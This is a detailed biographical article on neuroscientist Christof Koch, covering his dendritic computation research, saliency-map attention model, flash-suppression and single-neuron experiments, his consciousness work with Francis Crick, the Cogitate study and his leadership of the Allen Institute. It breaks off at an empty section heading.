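# Christof Koch: His Career and His Work on Consciousness

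## From physics in Tübingen to a laboratory at Caltech

Christof Koch (born November 13, 1956, in Kansas City, Missouri) is a German-American neuroscientist who trained as a physicist. He taught for more than 25 years at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in Pasadena, where he studied how single nerve cells compute and how the eye selects what to look at. His reputation outside those fields rests on his work on consciousness, which he began with Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. His main posts:

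- 1982–1986: postdoctoral fellow, Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT)
- 1986–2013: assistant professor, later full professor, Caltech
- from 2011: chief scientific officer of the Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle, and from 2015 its president
- since 2021: meritorious investigator at the Allen Institute and chief scientist of the Tiny Blue Dot Foundation in Santa Monica

Neurons are the brain's signalling cells. A typical neuron has a cell body, branching extensions called dendrites that receive signals, and one long fibre, the axon, that carries signals away. Signals pass between neurons at synapses, contacts where one cell releases a chemical that opens or closes channels in the membrane of the next. An excitatory synapse makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire a spike, a brief all-or-nothing electrical pulse, and an inhibitory synapse makes it less likely to fire.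 A neuron in the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, typically receives thousands of inputs.

Koch uses "consciousness" to mean felt experience, such as what it is like to see red. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2018), he explains the puzzle with a toothache. A receptor fires, and activity travels along the nerves and through a relay deep in the brain to the cortex. Physics can describe the ions that move along the way, but the puzzle is why any of this should hurt.

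### Training and first posts

Koch's father was a diplomat, and the family moved often. Koch took his baccalaureate at the Lycée Descartes in Rabat, Morocco, in 1974, then studied physics and philosophy in Tübingen, where he finished a master's degree in physics in 1980 and a doctorate in 1982. Valentin Braitenberg, a brain anatomist, and Tomaso Poggio, a physicist working on vision, supervised the thesis. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Christof Koch* correctly lists the degree as a German science doctorate from the University of Tübingen. Many biographies, including the one at Falling Walls, a Berlin science foundation, credit it to the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, where Koch did the work, but Max Planck Institutes do not grant degrees.

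Simulating neurons on a computer was unusual at the time. Koch told Physics Today that he was the only modeller at his first neurobiology conference in Germany, and that only two people came to his poster. When Poggio moved to MIT, Koch followed and spent four years there, in the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the department of brain and cognitive sciences. He shared an office with John Hopfield, a physicist on sabbatical who had helped to make brain theory respectable among physicists. Hopfield told him that Caltech wanted someone who looked at brains as an engineer and at computers as a biologist. Caltech's biologists and engineers each thought Koch belonged to the other field, until the provost created a post for him in both divisions.

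Biographies differ on when Koch's post at Caltech began. CBMM's *Christof Koch*, from an MIT research centre, gives 1986, and World Science Festival's *Christof Koch* gives 1987. The longer biography in the Allen Institute's *Christof Koch* includes both dates, with a first appointment as assistant professor in 1986 and a professorship "from 1987 until 2013". Most likely, some writers count from the appointment and others from the first full year in the job, though none of the three biographies confirms this. Koch's own count of 27 years at Caltech fits 1986.

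The post was attached to a new doctoral programme, Computation and Neural Systems. A graduate of the programme, writing in Fair Observer, recalls that its founders meant to create a field by applying the mathematics of physics, electronics and computer science to how information moves in living things. Koch had already taken this approach in his thesis.

### How a dendrite can compute

In the 1940s Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed a very simple model of the neuron, in which the cell adds up its excitatory inputs, subtracts the inhibitory ones, and fires if the total passes a threshold. On this view dendrites are only wires that bring the inputs to where the cell adds them. In his thesis, whose German title translates as "Nonlinear information processing in dendritic trees of arbitrary geometry", Koch asked whether the dendrites could do some of the computing themselves.

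The test case was a type of cell in the rabbit's retina that Horace Barlow and Bill Levick had described in 1964. These cells fire when a bar of light moves one way and stay silent when it moves the other way. Poggio and Koch (1987) recount the decisive experiment in *Synapses that Compute Motion*. Barlow and Levick flashed two neighbouring slits of light, first one at a time and then in sequence to imitate motion. When the sequence ran in the silent direction, the cell's response was at most half the sum of its responses to the separate flashes, so something was cancelling the excitation. Barlow and Levick proposed that each point on the retina sends excitation at once to one place and inhibition, a little later, to a neighbouring place. Motion in the preferred direction excites the cell before the inhibition arrives, while in the other direction the two arrive together. Motion across a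 small part of the cell's field of view was enough to produce the effect, so the cell had to contain many copies of the mechanism, and the cancelling had to happen somewhere in the dendrites.

In 1978 Vincent Torre and Poggio suggested a mechanism. Some inhibitory synapses open channels for chloride, which is in balance at about the neuron's resting voltage. Opening such a channel in a resting cell does nothing, so this is called "silent" or "shunting" inhibition. Poggio and Koch compare the channel to a hole in a water pipe. No water flows when there is no extra pressure inside, but if a nearby excitatory synapse pumps water in, the water escapes through the hole.

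A few lines of algebra show the size of the effect. Measure all voltages from rest. An excitatory synapse with conductance g_e (the ease with which current flows through it) pulls the membrane towards a voltage E. The silent synapse, with conductance g_i, and the membrane's ordinary leak, g_leak, both pull it back towards zero. The voltage V settles where the currents balance, at g_e(E − V) = (g_i + g_leak)V, and so

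V = E·g_e/(g_e + g_i + g_leak)

This is a special case of the steady-state equation that Heeger (2000) derives for a passive membrane in *Synaptic Input*. If E = 60 millivolts (mV) and g_e = g_leak = 1, then V without inhibition is 60 × 1/2, or 30 mV. Raising g_i to 8 lowers V to 60 × 1/10, or 6 mV. Without excitation, V is zero whatever the value of g_i. So the inhibition divides the response, here by five, whereas ordinary inhibition comes closer to subtracting from it. The membrane therefore acts approximately as an AND-NOT gate, with a high output only when excitation is present and inhibition is absent.

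The formula treats the neuron as a single compartment, all at one voltage, so it leaves out the position of a synapse. Many physiologists thought this was accurate enough for small neurons. Koch, Poggio and Torre (1982), in *Micronetworks in nerve cells*, argued that it can be badly wrong for branched cells. A voltage that starts at the tip of a thin branch can fade on its way to the cell body by orders of magnitude more than a voltage travelling from the cell body to the tip. Different branches can therefore have different voltages, and two synapses can interact locally without involving the rest of the cell.

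Koch, Poggio and Torre (1983), in *Nonlinear Interactions in a Dendritic Tree*, simulated one type of ganglion cell in the cat's retina. They found that the inhibitory conductance had to peak at about 50 nanosiemens or more and overlap substantially in time with the excitation, and that the inhibitory synapse had to lie on the direct path from the excitatory synapse to the cell body. Poggio and Koch report that inhibition 20 or 30 micrometres behind the excitation loses most of its power, and that on a neighbouring branch a distance of 5 or 10 micrometres is enough to make it useless. This strict path condition makes the scheme interesting because it lets many vetoes operate in one cell without disturbing one another. In an earlier memo with the same title, Poggio and Koch (1981) put the number of independent operations in a single dendritic tree in the hundreds.

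The rule about position has lasted. Jadi, Polsky and colleagues (2012), in *Location-Dependent Effects of Inhibition on Local Spiking in Pyramidal Neuron Dendrites*, call Koch's paper the first systematic study of the question and cite later recordings from the hippocampus that agree with it. Their own experiments show that the rule needs additions, because Koch had mostly assumed passive dendrites and many dendrites in the cortex produce local spikes. In slices of cortex, inhibition on the dendrite nearly tripled the stimulation needed for such a spike, on average over six cells, but hardly changed the spike's height. Inhibition at the cell body cut the height measured there by 31 percent and barely changed the threshold. Qian and Sejnowski (1990), in *When is an inhibitory synapse effective?*, point out that the cable equations Koch used assume constant ion concentrations. In very small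 structures, such as the spines on which many synapses sit, chloride can build up and weaken the veto.

The idea did less well as an account of the retina. Drugs that block the inhibitory transmitter GABA do abolish the cells' preference for one direction, as the theory requires. But Poggio and Koch had themselves suggested that the computation might instead take place one step earlier, in the dendrites of starburst amacrine cells, which send signals to the ganglion cells. In 2002 Thomas Euler, Peter Detwiler and Winfried Denk measured calcium in starburst dendrites and found that these dendrites were already selective for direction, so the signals that reach the ganglion cell are already partly sorted by direction.

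### The saliency map

While at MIT, Koch also worked on attention with the vision scientist Shimon Ullman. People cannot examine a whole scene in detail at once, so the brain has to select where to look first. In *Shifts in Selective Visual Attention* (1985), Koch and Ullman proposed that the brain keeps a saliency map, which scores each place in the visual scene by how much it stands out, whatever the reason. A red berry among leaves and a moving car on a still street would both score high on the same scale. In *A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis* (1998), Laurent Itti, Koch and Ernst Niebur turned the proposal into a working program that runs in four steps.

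1. *Feature maps.* The program copies the image at nine scales, from fine to coarse, and compares each point with its surroundings by subtracting a coarse copy from a finer one. It does this for brightness, for the colour pairs red–green and blue–yellow, and for edges at four angles. The result is 42 maps: 6 for brightness, 12 for colour and 24 for edges.
2. *Combination.* Simply adding 42 maps would bury a single odd item under the clutter. The program first stretches every map to the same range and then multiplies it by (M − m)², where M is the highest peak and m the average of the other local peaks. If M is 10 and the other peaks average 2, the factor is 64; if they average 9, it is 1. A map with one lone peak therefore counts for far more than a map with dozens of equal ones. The program then merges the maps for each kind of feature and averages the three results into the saliency map.
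3. *Winner-take-all.* Simulated neurons, one for each place on the map, add up their input until one of them fires. That one resets all the others, and attention goes to its location.
4. *Inhibition of return.* The program now suppresses the winning region for 500 to 900 milliseconds of simulated time, so that the next strongest place can win. Without this step attention would stay at the first winner for good.

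The program does not recognise objects or learn. This made it easy to run on any photograph, and in computer vision it became the standard starting point for predicting where people look and for cropping or compressing images. It also limited how well the program could predict gaze. Koch's publications, listed in Caltech Library's *Koch, Christof*, show that by 2008 his own group was adding a face detector, because people look at faces whether or not the faces stand out. In the same year the group reported that a viewer's task can immediately reverse the effect of saliency. By 2011 Koch and Qi Zhao were fitting the weights to recorded eye movements. Deep neural networks trained on such recordings have since replaced the 1998 design as predictors of gaze, though researchers still use it as a baseline. It is still an open question whether any one region of the brain holds a single saliency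 map.

### Continuous flash suppression

Attention selects what people look at, which makes it hard to distinguish from consciousness. To study the two separately, Koch needed images that reach the eye without the viewer seeing them. An older method, binocular rivalry, shows a different picture to each eye. The viewer sees one picture and then the other, switching every few seconds at moments the experimenter cannot choose.

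Naotsugu Tsuchiya, then Koch's doctoral student, found a much stronger way to suppress an image. In *Continuous Flash Suppression Reduces Negative Afterimages* (2005), Tsuchiya and Koch showed a steady image to one eye and flashed a changing series of bright patterns, about ten a second, to the other. The steady image stayed invisible for at least ten times as long as in rivalry. A 2006 follow-up measured the depth of the suppression. Viewers needed more than 20 times the normal contrast to detect a probe in the suppressed eye, compared with about three times in rivalry.

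The 2005 experiment used the method to study afterimages, the negative images that people see after staring at a picture. Suppressing the picture with flashes to the other eye halved the strength of its afterimage, and more complete suppression weakened it further. Scientists had mostly placed the origin of afterimages in the retina, but signals from the two eyes meet only later, in the brain, so flashes to one eye should not affect an afterimage formed entirely in the retina of the other. From one trial to the next, the afterimage was just as strong whether or not the viewer had glimpsed the hidden picture. Tsuchiya and Koch concluded that afterimages depend partly on neurons that receive input from both eyes, and that these are not the neurons whose activity goes with seeing.

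In 2007 Koch and Tsuchiya went further in *Attention and Consciousness: Two Distinct Brain Processes*, arguing that each can occur without the other. It is now fairly uncontroversial that attention can act on things people do not see; for instance, images hidden by flash suppression can draw attention to their location. Consciousness without attention is harder to show. Koch relied on experiments such as his 2002 study with Fei-Fei Li, Rufin VanRullen and Pietro Perona, in which people kept busy with a demanding task at the centre of the screen could still tell whether a photograph flashed at the edge contained an animal. Michael Cohen and colleagues objected in 2012, in *The Attentional Requirements of Consciousness*, that the central task had left some attention to spare, since performance on the photographs fell when the task was harder. They concluded that attention is necessary but not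 sufficient for consciousness. Tsuchiya, Koch and the philosopher Ned Block replied the same year.

Another result supporting Koch's side came from a 2010 experiment in which Jeroen van Boxtel, Tsuchiya and Koch varied attention and visibility independently. Paying attention to a pattern shortened its afterimage, while seeing the pattern lengthened it. These opposite effects are good evidence that attention and consciousness are separate processes. They do not settle whether anyone can be conscious of something without paying any attention to it, because an experimenter can reduce a person's attention but cannot show that it has reached zero.

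Hagar Gelbard-Sagiv, working with Koch and others, reported in 2016 that faces hidden by flash suppression influenced how people later processed a face's identity only when the viewers could still see some simpler feature of the hidden face, such as its colour or location. The effect disappeared when they saw nothing at all. Many claims about how much the brain can do unconsciously rest on flash suppression, and this result weakens the more ambitious ones.

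### Neurons that respond to one person

The other experiment of 2005 was possible only because some epilepsy patients have electrodes surgically implanted in their brains. Itzhak Fried, a neurosurgeon at the University of California, Los Angeles, implants them when drugs do not control a patient's seizures, in order to find where the seizures begin. While the patients wait in hospital for seizures to occur, some agree to look at pictures. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, Leila Reddy, Gabriel Kreiman, Koch and Fried recorded from eight such patients for *Invariant Visual Representation by Single Neurons in the Human Brain*. The electrodes were in the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the side of the brain that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory.

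In each experiment, the team first showed the patient about 90 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, and noted which ones made a neuron fire. Then they showed three to eight different views of each person or thing in those pictures. They recorded 993 units, meaning single neurons or small clusters that the electrode could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded to one person or thing across different views. One unit responded to seven different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all to 80 other pictures, including some of her with Brad Pitt. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her masked as Catwoman, and her written name, which have no set of lines and colours in common.

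A "Jennifer Aniston neuron" probably responds to many things, although the press liked the idea of one cell per person. If each neuron responded to only one of the many thousands of subjects that an adult can recognise, a team with 90 pictures and a few dozen neurons per session would almost never have found a match. In 2006, Stephen Waydo, a student of Koch's, worked through the statistics with the group and estimated that each such neuron probably responds to between 50 and 150 different things, and that a very large number of neurons respond to each thing.

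These cells are also a poor candidate for the seat of visual experience, because people who lose both hippocampi still see normally but can't form new memories. The neurons seem more likely to help people store and recall whom they have seen. This is consistent with a 2009 study by the same group, which found that some of the cells also fire when a person's name is spoken.

### Textbooks, summer schools and students

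Koch collected the work on dendrites in *Biophysics of Computation* (1999), a textbook about how single neurons process information. *Methods in Neuronal Modeling*, edited with Idan Segev and in its second edition by 1998, covers techniques for simulating neurons. The 1999 book is still in use. Slides for *Neural Computation Week 4*, from the Donders Institute, a Dutch brain research centre, cite it for the divisive inhibition Koch had worked on for his thesis.

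He also helped found three summer schools. Methods in Computational Neuroscience began at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in 1988, when few universities taught the subject. The school in Telluride, Colorado, which followed in 1994, is for engineers who build electronic circuits modeled on nervous systems. The Dynamic Brain course on San Juan Island, near Seattle, began in 2014.

Caltech's *Koch, Christof* lists 36 theses under his supervision, one of them a master's thesis. ARC-Cogitate's *Christof Koch*, from a research consortium on consciousness, gives a total of about 50 doctoral students. The thesis topics range from motion-sensing chips modelled on the fly's eye to fear conditioning in people. Itti finished in 2000 with a thesis on the attention models, Kreiman in 2002 with one on recordings from Fried's patients, and Tsuchiya in 2006. Fei-Fei Li, the best known of his students, took her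 doctorate at Caltech in 2005 with Perona as her main adviser and Koch as the second, which is presumably why the Mathematics Genealogy Project includes her among his students and Caltech's list does not. She later led the creation of ImageNet, the collection of millions of labelled photographs on which deep neural networks overtook older methods of computer vision in 2012.

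## The search with Francis Crick for the neural correlates of consciousness

Koch's experiments on hidden images and on patients' neurons were part of a larger project that he began with Francis Crick in the 1980s. Crick left England for the Salk Institute in La Jolla, California, in 1976, and soon came to see consciousness as the great unexplored question in biology. According to *The Quest of Christof Koch*, a 2005 profile in Scientific American, the two met in Tübingen in 1979, while Koch was a student. They began to discuss consciousness regularly in 1986, when Crick was 70 and Koch, at 29, arrived at Caltech, two hours from the Salk Institute. Koch told Physics Today that they began studying the subject scientifically in 1989.

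Colleagues warned Koch, who did not yet have tenure, that working on a theory of consciousness was professional suicide. Crick and Koch (1990), in *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness*, trace this attitude partly to behaviourism, the school of psychology that accepted only observable behaviour as data. They also acknowledge that most researchers saw no useful way to approach the problem. Crick had much less to lose because he already had a Nobel Prize. His biographer Matthew Cobb, interviewed in Why Evolution Is True's *My brief interview of Matthew Cobb about his new biography* (2026), credits him with making the subject scientifically respectable. Crick's reputation probably also gave Koch some protection.

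### What to look for and what to leave aside

The neural correlates of consciousness, or NCC, are the smallest set of brain mechanisms that together suffice for a particular conscious experience. Requiring the smallest set excludes much of the brain. Damage to the brainstem, for example, can put a person in a coma, but the brainstem does not determine whether someone sees a face or a house. In 1990 Crick and Koch compared it to a television's power supply, which the set needs but which is hardly its characteristic part. The NCC must also be sufficient, so if certain neurons are the NCC for seeing a face, making them fire should make a person see a face when none is there.

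Crick and Koch left out everything they thought would lead to fruitless argument. They gave no formal definition of consciousness, because they thought a premature one would mislead, and they did not ask what consciousness is for. They assumed that the higher mammals have some of the essential features of consciousness, so experiments on monkeys would be relevant, and they postponed the study of self-consciousness. They also put aside questions about qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as whether your red looks like mine.

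Crick and Koch chose vision because it works in much the same way in monkeys and people, and because physiologists already knew a lot about it. Vision also allows simple experiments such as binocular rivalry, in which each eye is shown a different picture. The pictures stay the same while the viewer's experience switches between them, so neurons that switch along with the experience are candidates for the neural correlates of consciousness. The approach rests on an assumption they called tentative, that seeing, pain and other kinds of experience share one or a few basic mechanisms.

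### Binding by rhythm (1990)

A macaque's visual cortex has perhaps two dozen areas. Neurons in the area called MT respond mostly to motion and depth, and those in V4 to colour and shape. Yet a person watching a friend talk sees one moving, coloured face. The brain can't have a separate neuron for every combination of object, colour and position, because there are far too many. The binding problem is the question of how neurons in different areas temporarily come to act as a unit.

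Some binding needs no special mechanism, because genes and early development connect a neuron so that it responds to a line, and long practice does something similar for the letters of the alphabet. Crick and Koch wanted to explain how the brain binds combinations of features it may never have encountered. They suggested that attention first selects one location, perhaps using the saliency map that Koch had proposed with Shimon Ullman. Feedback then makes the neurons responding to that location fire in near-synchrony, probably at 40 to 70 Hz. This gives the group more influence, because spikes affect a receiving neuron more when they arrive together than when they are scattered in time. Finally, the rhythm activates short-term memory, which holds the object for a few seconds.

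The frequency came mainly from recordings in cats. In 1989 Charles Gray, Wolf Singer and colleagues recorded from two neurons about 7 millimetres apart in the visual cortex. The neurons' rhythms, at about 50 Hz, were more strongly correlated when one long bar moved past than when two shorter bars moved separately. This was good evidence that synchrony between neurons is related to whether they are responding to the same object. There was no experimental support for the step from rhythm to memory, as Crick and Koch said themselves.

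Crick and Koch proposed two forms of visual awareness, because people would have tunnel vision if they were aware only of what they attended to. Working awareness, the slower form, involves attention, binding and short-term memory. Fleeting awareness would account for the rest of the scene. It depends on iconic memory, which holds many simple features but fades in about half a second. Crick and Koch expected fleeting awareness to be hard to study and were not sure that it existed.

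By 2003 Crick and Koch no longer believed that synchronised firing was enough for consciousness, but they thought it might help a group of neurons compete against others. In 2016 Koch reviewed the evidence with Marcello Massimini, Melanie Boly and Giulio Tononi, and they were more critical of gamma oscillations, the usual name for rhythms in roughly this range. Gamma synchrony can persist or even increase in early non-dreaming sleep, under anaesthesia and during seizures, so it is not sufficient for consciousness. It is not necessary for seeing either. Electrodes on the human visual cortex pick up strong gamma oscillations when a person looks at a striped pattern, but not reliably when the person looks at photographs of natural scenes, which are just as visible. Many of the early studies had also failed to separate seeing from attending. When experimenters separated the two, the higher gamma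 frequencies correlated with attention, whether or not people saw the image, although a middle range still correlated with seeing.

### The primary visual cortex (1995)

Signals from the eyes enter the cortex mainly through the primary visual cortex, or V1. In 1995 Crick and Koch proposed that people are not directly aware of the activity there. They reasoned that the function of visual awareness is to give the brain's best interpretation of a scene to the regions towards the front that plan voluntary action. Neurons that contribute directly to awareness should therefore send their axons to the front of the brain, but in monkeys V1 has no direct connection to it. On this view people need V1 to see, much as they need the retina, but the experience arises elsewhere.

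Most of the later evidence supports the idea that the primary visual cortex (V1) is not part of the neural correlates of consciousness (NCC). When monkeys are shown a different picture in each eye, a setup called binocular rivalry, most V1 neurons respond to the pictures regardless of which one the monkey reports seeing, while activity in higher areas matches the report. Researchers can also read the orientation of a hidden pattern from activity in a person's V1 when the person cannot guess it. However, some brain-imaging studies have found that activity in human V1 does change with perception during rivalry. Koch and his co-authors concluded in 2016 that V1 is not part of the NCC for the features tested so far, but left open whether it contributes fine detail or exact position.

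Crick and Koch excluded the primary visual cortex (V1) from the neural correlates of consciousness because it lacks a direct connection to the front of the brain. Their conclusion has held up better than their argument for it, since by 2016 Koch doubted that visual experience requires the front of the brain.

### Competing coalitions (2003)

In 2003 Crick and Koch replaced the single rhythm with a competition among temporary coalitions of neurons. The neurons in each coalition excite one another. The winning coalition lasts for a while, and the person is conscious of its content. Scientific American gives the example of someone admiring a building when a bird flies into view. The signals reach V1, but the person sees the bird only if its coalition beats the ones for the building and for an approaching red car. Attention biases the competition, as journalists and pollsters might bias an election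 by concentrating on certain issues.

Each feature in a coalition needs its own "essential node", a small group of neurons that represents that feature explicitly. If brain damage destroys the node for colour, the patient sees only shades of grey, but vision is otherwise normal. This part of the proposal has good causal support. Electrical stimulation of the face areas on the right side of the brain can make people see faces or distort the ones they see, and damage to these areas leaves people unable to recognise familiar faces.

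Crick and Koch also speculated that the NCC might consist of neurons that send signals from the back of the cortex to the front, with the front in some sense "looking at" the back. Most of the evidence since then is against the front being necessary for consciousness. In 2014 Stefan Frässle and colleagues studied rivalry both when people pressed a button to report what they saw and when the researchers inferred it from their eye movements and pupils. Without the button, activity in the frontal areas disappeared while areas further back stayed active, which suggests that much of the frontal activity in older experiments had come from the reporting. Patients who lose large parts of both frontal lobes remain conscious. When researchers woke sleepers and asked whether they had been dreaming, activity towards the back of the cortex distinguished those who had from those who hadn't, although thought-like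 dreams also involved a frontal region.

The 2016 review therefore placed the best candidates for the NCC in a "hot zone" at the back of the cortex, where the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet. Other specialists disagree. In *Are the Neural Correlates of Consciousness in the Front* (2017), Boly, Massimini, Koch and colleagues acknowledge that the role of the frontal cortex is still debated, and the journal ran a companion paper defending the frontal theories.

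### The claustrum (2005)

The claustrum is a thin sheet of neurons beneath the cortex. It had interested Crick and Koch since 1990, when they called it ideally placed to help synchronise neurons in distant areas. Crick and Koch (2005) developed this idea into the hypothesis that the claustrum might combine the separate parts of an experience into one, because it exchanges signals with almost every region of the cortex. They compared the cortex to an orchestra and the claustrum to its conductor.

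This was Crick's last paper. Koch recalls in the Scientific American article *Neuronal "Superhub" Might Generate Consciousness* that Crick, who had terminal colon cancer, phoned on the way to the hospital to say he would still correct the manuscript. He dictated the changes from the clinic. Two days later, on his deathbed, he hallucinated an argument with Koch about the claustrum.

One case seemed to support the idea. When doctors stimulated the tissue just beneath an epilepsy patient's claustrum, the patient stared blankly until the current stopped and remembered nothing of it afterwards. But another patient stayed conscious after an infection had destroyed the claustrum on both sides, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that consciousness depends on it. Mathur (2014), in *The claustrum in review*, describes recordings from cats in which sight and touch have separate, orderly areas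 in the claustrum. In monkeys, according to *The mystery of claustral neural circuits and recent updates on its role*, the neurons mostly respond to one sense at a time and do not combine the senses. Animals with an inactivated claustrum are easier to distract, so the claustrum now seems more likely to play a part in attention. Yaden, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Psychedelics and Consciousness*, conclude that recent work does not support a binding function in humans.

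### *The Quest for Consciousness*

Koch set out the joint programme in *The Quest for Consciousness* (2004), which presents the framework of coalitions and the experimental evidence for it. The neurologist Oliver Sacks told Scientific American that Koch's was the most promising approach to the problem. In *Consciousness*, a review for The New York Review of Books, Searle (2005) called Koch's book the best on the subject by a neuroscientist that he had seen in the past few years and praised its clear view of the state of research.

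The philosopher John Searle shared Koch's view that brain processes cause consciousness but objected to his search for the correlate of one experience at a time, such as the sight of a face. Searle argued that a face appears only to someone who is already conscious, so seeing it modifies a "unified field" of experience that already exists. He concluded that researchers should ask how a conscious brain differs from an unconscious one. Koch later took up much of this point. The 2016 review distinguishes the NCC for a particular content from the "full" NCC for being conscious at all, and draws on studies of sleep, anaesthesia and coma for the second.

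### The bet with David Chalmers

The philosopher David Chalmers is best known for the "hard problem", the question of why brain processes come with any experience at all. In June 1998 he and Koch were in a bar in Bremen after a day of conference talks. According to New Scientist (2018), Koch bet him a case of fine wine that within 25 years someone would discover "a specific signature of consciousness in the brain". In John Horgan's account, in Scientific American's *A 25-Year-Old Bet about Consciousness Has Finally Been Settled*, the bet was that researchers would find a "clear" neural pattern underlying consciousness by 2023. In both versions, Koch would win if researchers found the correlates, even if the hard problem remained unsolved.

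Koch conceded the bet in June 2023 at a conference in New York, where the first results were presented from Cogitate, a consortium that had tested two leading theories against each other. Some of each theory's predictions had failed, and no signature of consciousness had emerged that both sides could accept. Readers of Leiter Reports (2023), a philosophy blog, noticed that press accounts of the wine differed. Nature reported a case of Portuguese wine and Science a bottle of 1978 Madeira, though both may be right, since Madeira is Portuguese.

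### The Cogitate study

Consciousness researchers seldom test theories against each other. *Consciousness science* (Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth, 2025) cites a survey in which only 7 percent of experiments tested more than one theory. The Cogitate project had supporters of two rival theories agree in advance on what each theory predicted and what would count as failure, and then had neutral teams collect and analyse the data. One was integrated information theory (IIT), Tononi's theory that a system is conscious to the degree that its parts, as one whole, have causal power over themselves. The other was global neuronal workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when it is broadcast widely across the brain. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), published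 in *Nature*, reports the full results. Koch and Chalmers are both co-authors.

Of the study's 256 participants, 120 had functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen, and 102 had magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains. All of them looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, which appeared for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and faced left, right or forward. They watched for particular targets, so only some of the pictures were relevant to the task.

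| | IIT predicted | Workspace theory predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the brain holds the content | Mainly at the back; adding the front should not help | The prefrontal cortex also holds it | Both regions distinguished faces from objects. Orientation was clear at the back and mostly absent at the front. Adding the front did not help. |
| What happens while the picture stays on | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | The front responds briefly when the picture appears and again when it goes | Some activity at the back lasted, though not for orientation. The front responded to the start but not, as predicted, to the end. |
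| Which areas synchronise | Early and higher visual areas, throughout | Higher visual areas and the front, briefly | The agreed measure supported neither theory. A second measure found brief links of both kinds. |

The electrode recordings gave the most precise results. Using activity at the back of the brain, software could tell faces from objects with more than 95 percent accuracy, compared with about 70 percent using activity at the front and 50 percent by guessing. Of 657 electrodes at the back, 25 showed activity that lasted as long as the picture was shown. None of the 655 at the front showed the double response that workspace theory required.

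The missing second response is a serious problem for workspace theory. The same frontal regions responded strongly when the picture appeared, so the recordings were sensitive enough to detect a second response, and a picture's disappearance changes what a person sees. IIT's main failure was the lack of lasting synchrony at the back of the cortex, but the evidence for this is weaker because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas. IIT's successes are also weaker evidence for it than they seem, since several other theories place visual experience at the back of the cortex too.

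Ferrante and colleagues gave no overall verdict. They point out that every picture was plainly visible, so the experiment could test predictions but was not designed to find the NCC. It also included no recordings from single neurons, which Crick and Koch had considered essential. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), which Koch co-authored, describes a plan to test the two theories in monkeys and mice.

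### Can correlates explain experience?

If someone found the exact neurons whose activity goes with seeing red, it would still be unclear why this activity feels like anything. *In response to Consciousness*, a letter by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad about Searle's review, makes this point against both Searle and Koch, arguing that they were looking for correlates and that the explanation would have to come later.

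Crick and Koch agreed that nobody had a plausible account of how the redness of red could arise from the brain. Tackling the problem directly seemed fruitless, so they planned to find the neural correlates of consciousness first, explain them in causal terms, and hope that this would make the problem of qualia clearer. This strategy is a sound reason to do the experiments, and researchers have learned a good deal from them about which parts of the brain vision needs. But it gives no reason to expect that the hard problem will eventually be solved, and the search for the neural correlates is still unfinished.

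Two of the Cogitate authors, the philosopher Francis Fallon and the psychologist Michael Pitts, think that the programme has stalled because people mistakenly believe that waking life is a continuous "stream" of conscious representations. In The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026), they suggest that experience may be more like ragtime, with offbeat notes and uneven rhythms. If so, the second Cogitate prediction rests on a false assumption, that people go on experiencing a picture for as long as it stays on the screen. A lack of lasting activity might then mean only that the experience had lapsed. The criticism applies less to Crick and Koch, who had guessed in 2003 that visual awareness is a series of snapshots of varying length.

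## Running the Allen Institute for Brain Science

Crick and Koch had considered recordings from single neurons essential, but a university laboratory could make them only on a small scale. In 2011 Koch joined the Allen Institute for Brain Science, which had the money to do far more.

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, set up the Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle in 2003 as a non-profit organisation for basic research. *Tattooed scientists are taking over!*, by the science writer Carl Zimmer, puts the founding gift at $100 million, and by 2012 Allen had committed about $500 million. The staff spent the first eight years making atlases that show where in the brain each gene is active. According to slides from the Allen Institute for Brain Science (2013), this work produced 3.2 million slices of tissue and 200 million measurements of gene activity.

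Koch could have stayed at Caltech for the rest of his life, but he told Physics Today that he left partly because he likes challenges and partly because he had become restless in his personal life and was looking for "Christof 2.0". He joined the Allen Institute as chief scientific officer in 2011, kept his Caltech professorship until 2013, and became president of the institute in 2015. Some biographies list him as president from 2011, but his slides for a talk on March 30, 2015 still give his title as chief scientific officer.

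In his slides *Brain Observatories*, Koch (2015) describes the institute as something between a university and a biotech start-up. It had grown from 160 staff in 2011 to 310, with a budget of about $80 million a year, and planned to reach 500 staff by 2021. By 2018 the budget was roughly $100 million, but Koch's team still had only a little over 330 people.

### The case for brain observatories

Thousands of laboratories study the brain, each with its own questions, animals and equipment, so their results are hard to compare or combine. Koch and Reid (2012) argued in *Observatories of the mind* that a large project at the institute could help unify neuroscience. Clay Reid, a specialist in the visual cortex, had joined the institute to work on the project.

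Koch also thought many of the results were wrong. He told Physics Today that two out of three experiments in brain imaging, cancer biology and psychology cannot be reproduced, and called this a scandal. The figure is a loose estimate for three very different fields, but it is roughly right for psychology, where the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 published studies in 2015 and got a statistically significant result again in about 36 percent. Koch blamed fierce competition between scientists and the complexity of living things, and wanted standard methods and free access to all the data.

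Koch modeled his idea of a brain observatory on astronomy, in which many researchers share a few large telescopes. A brain observatory records brain activity by one standard procedure and publishes everything. Koch acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because astronomers all look at the same sky and every mouse is different. Unlike astronomers, neuroscientists can also manipulate what they observe, by turning single neurons on and off within milliseconds.

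The plan was to run for ten years, from 2012 to early 2022. One programme would catalogue the types of neurons in mouse and human brains. The other, MindScope, would record the activity of neurons in the mouse visual system.

### Why Koch expected slow progress

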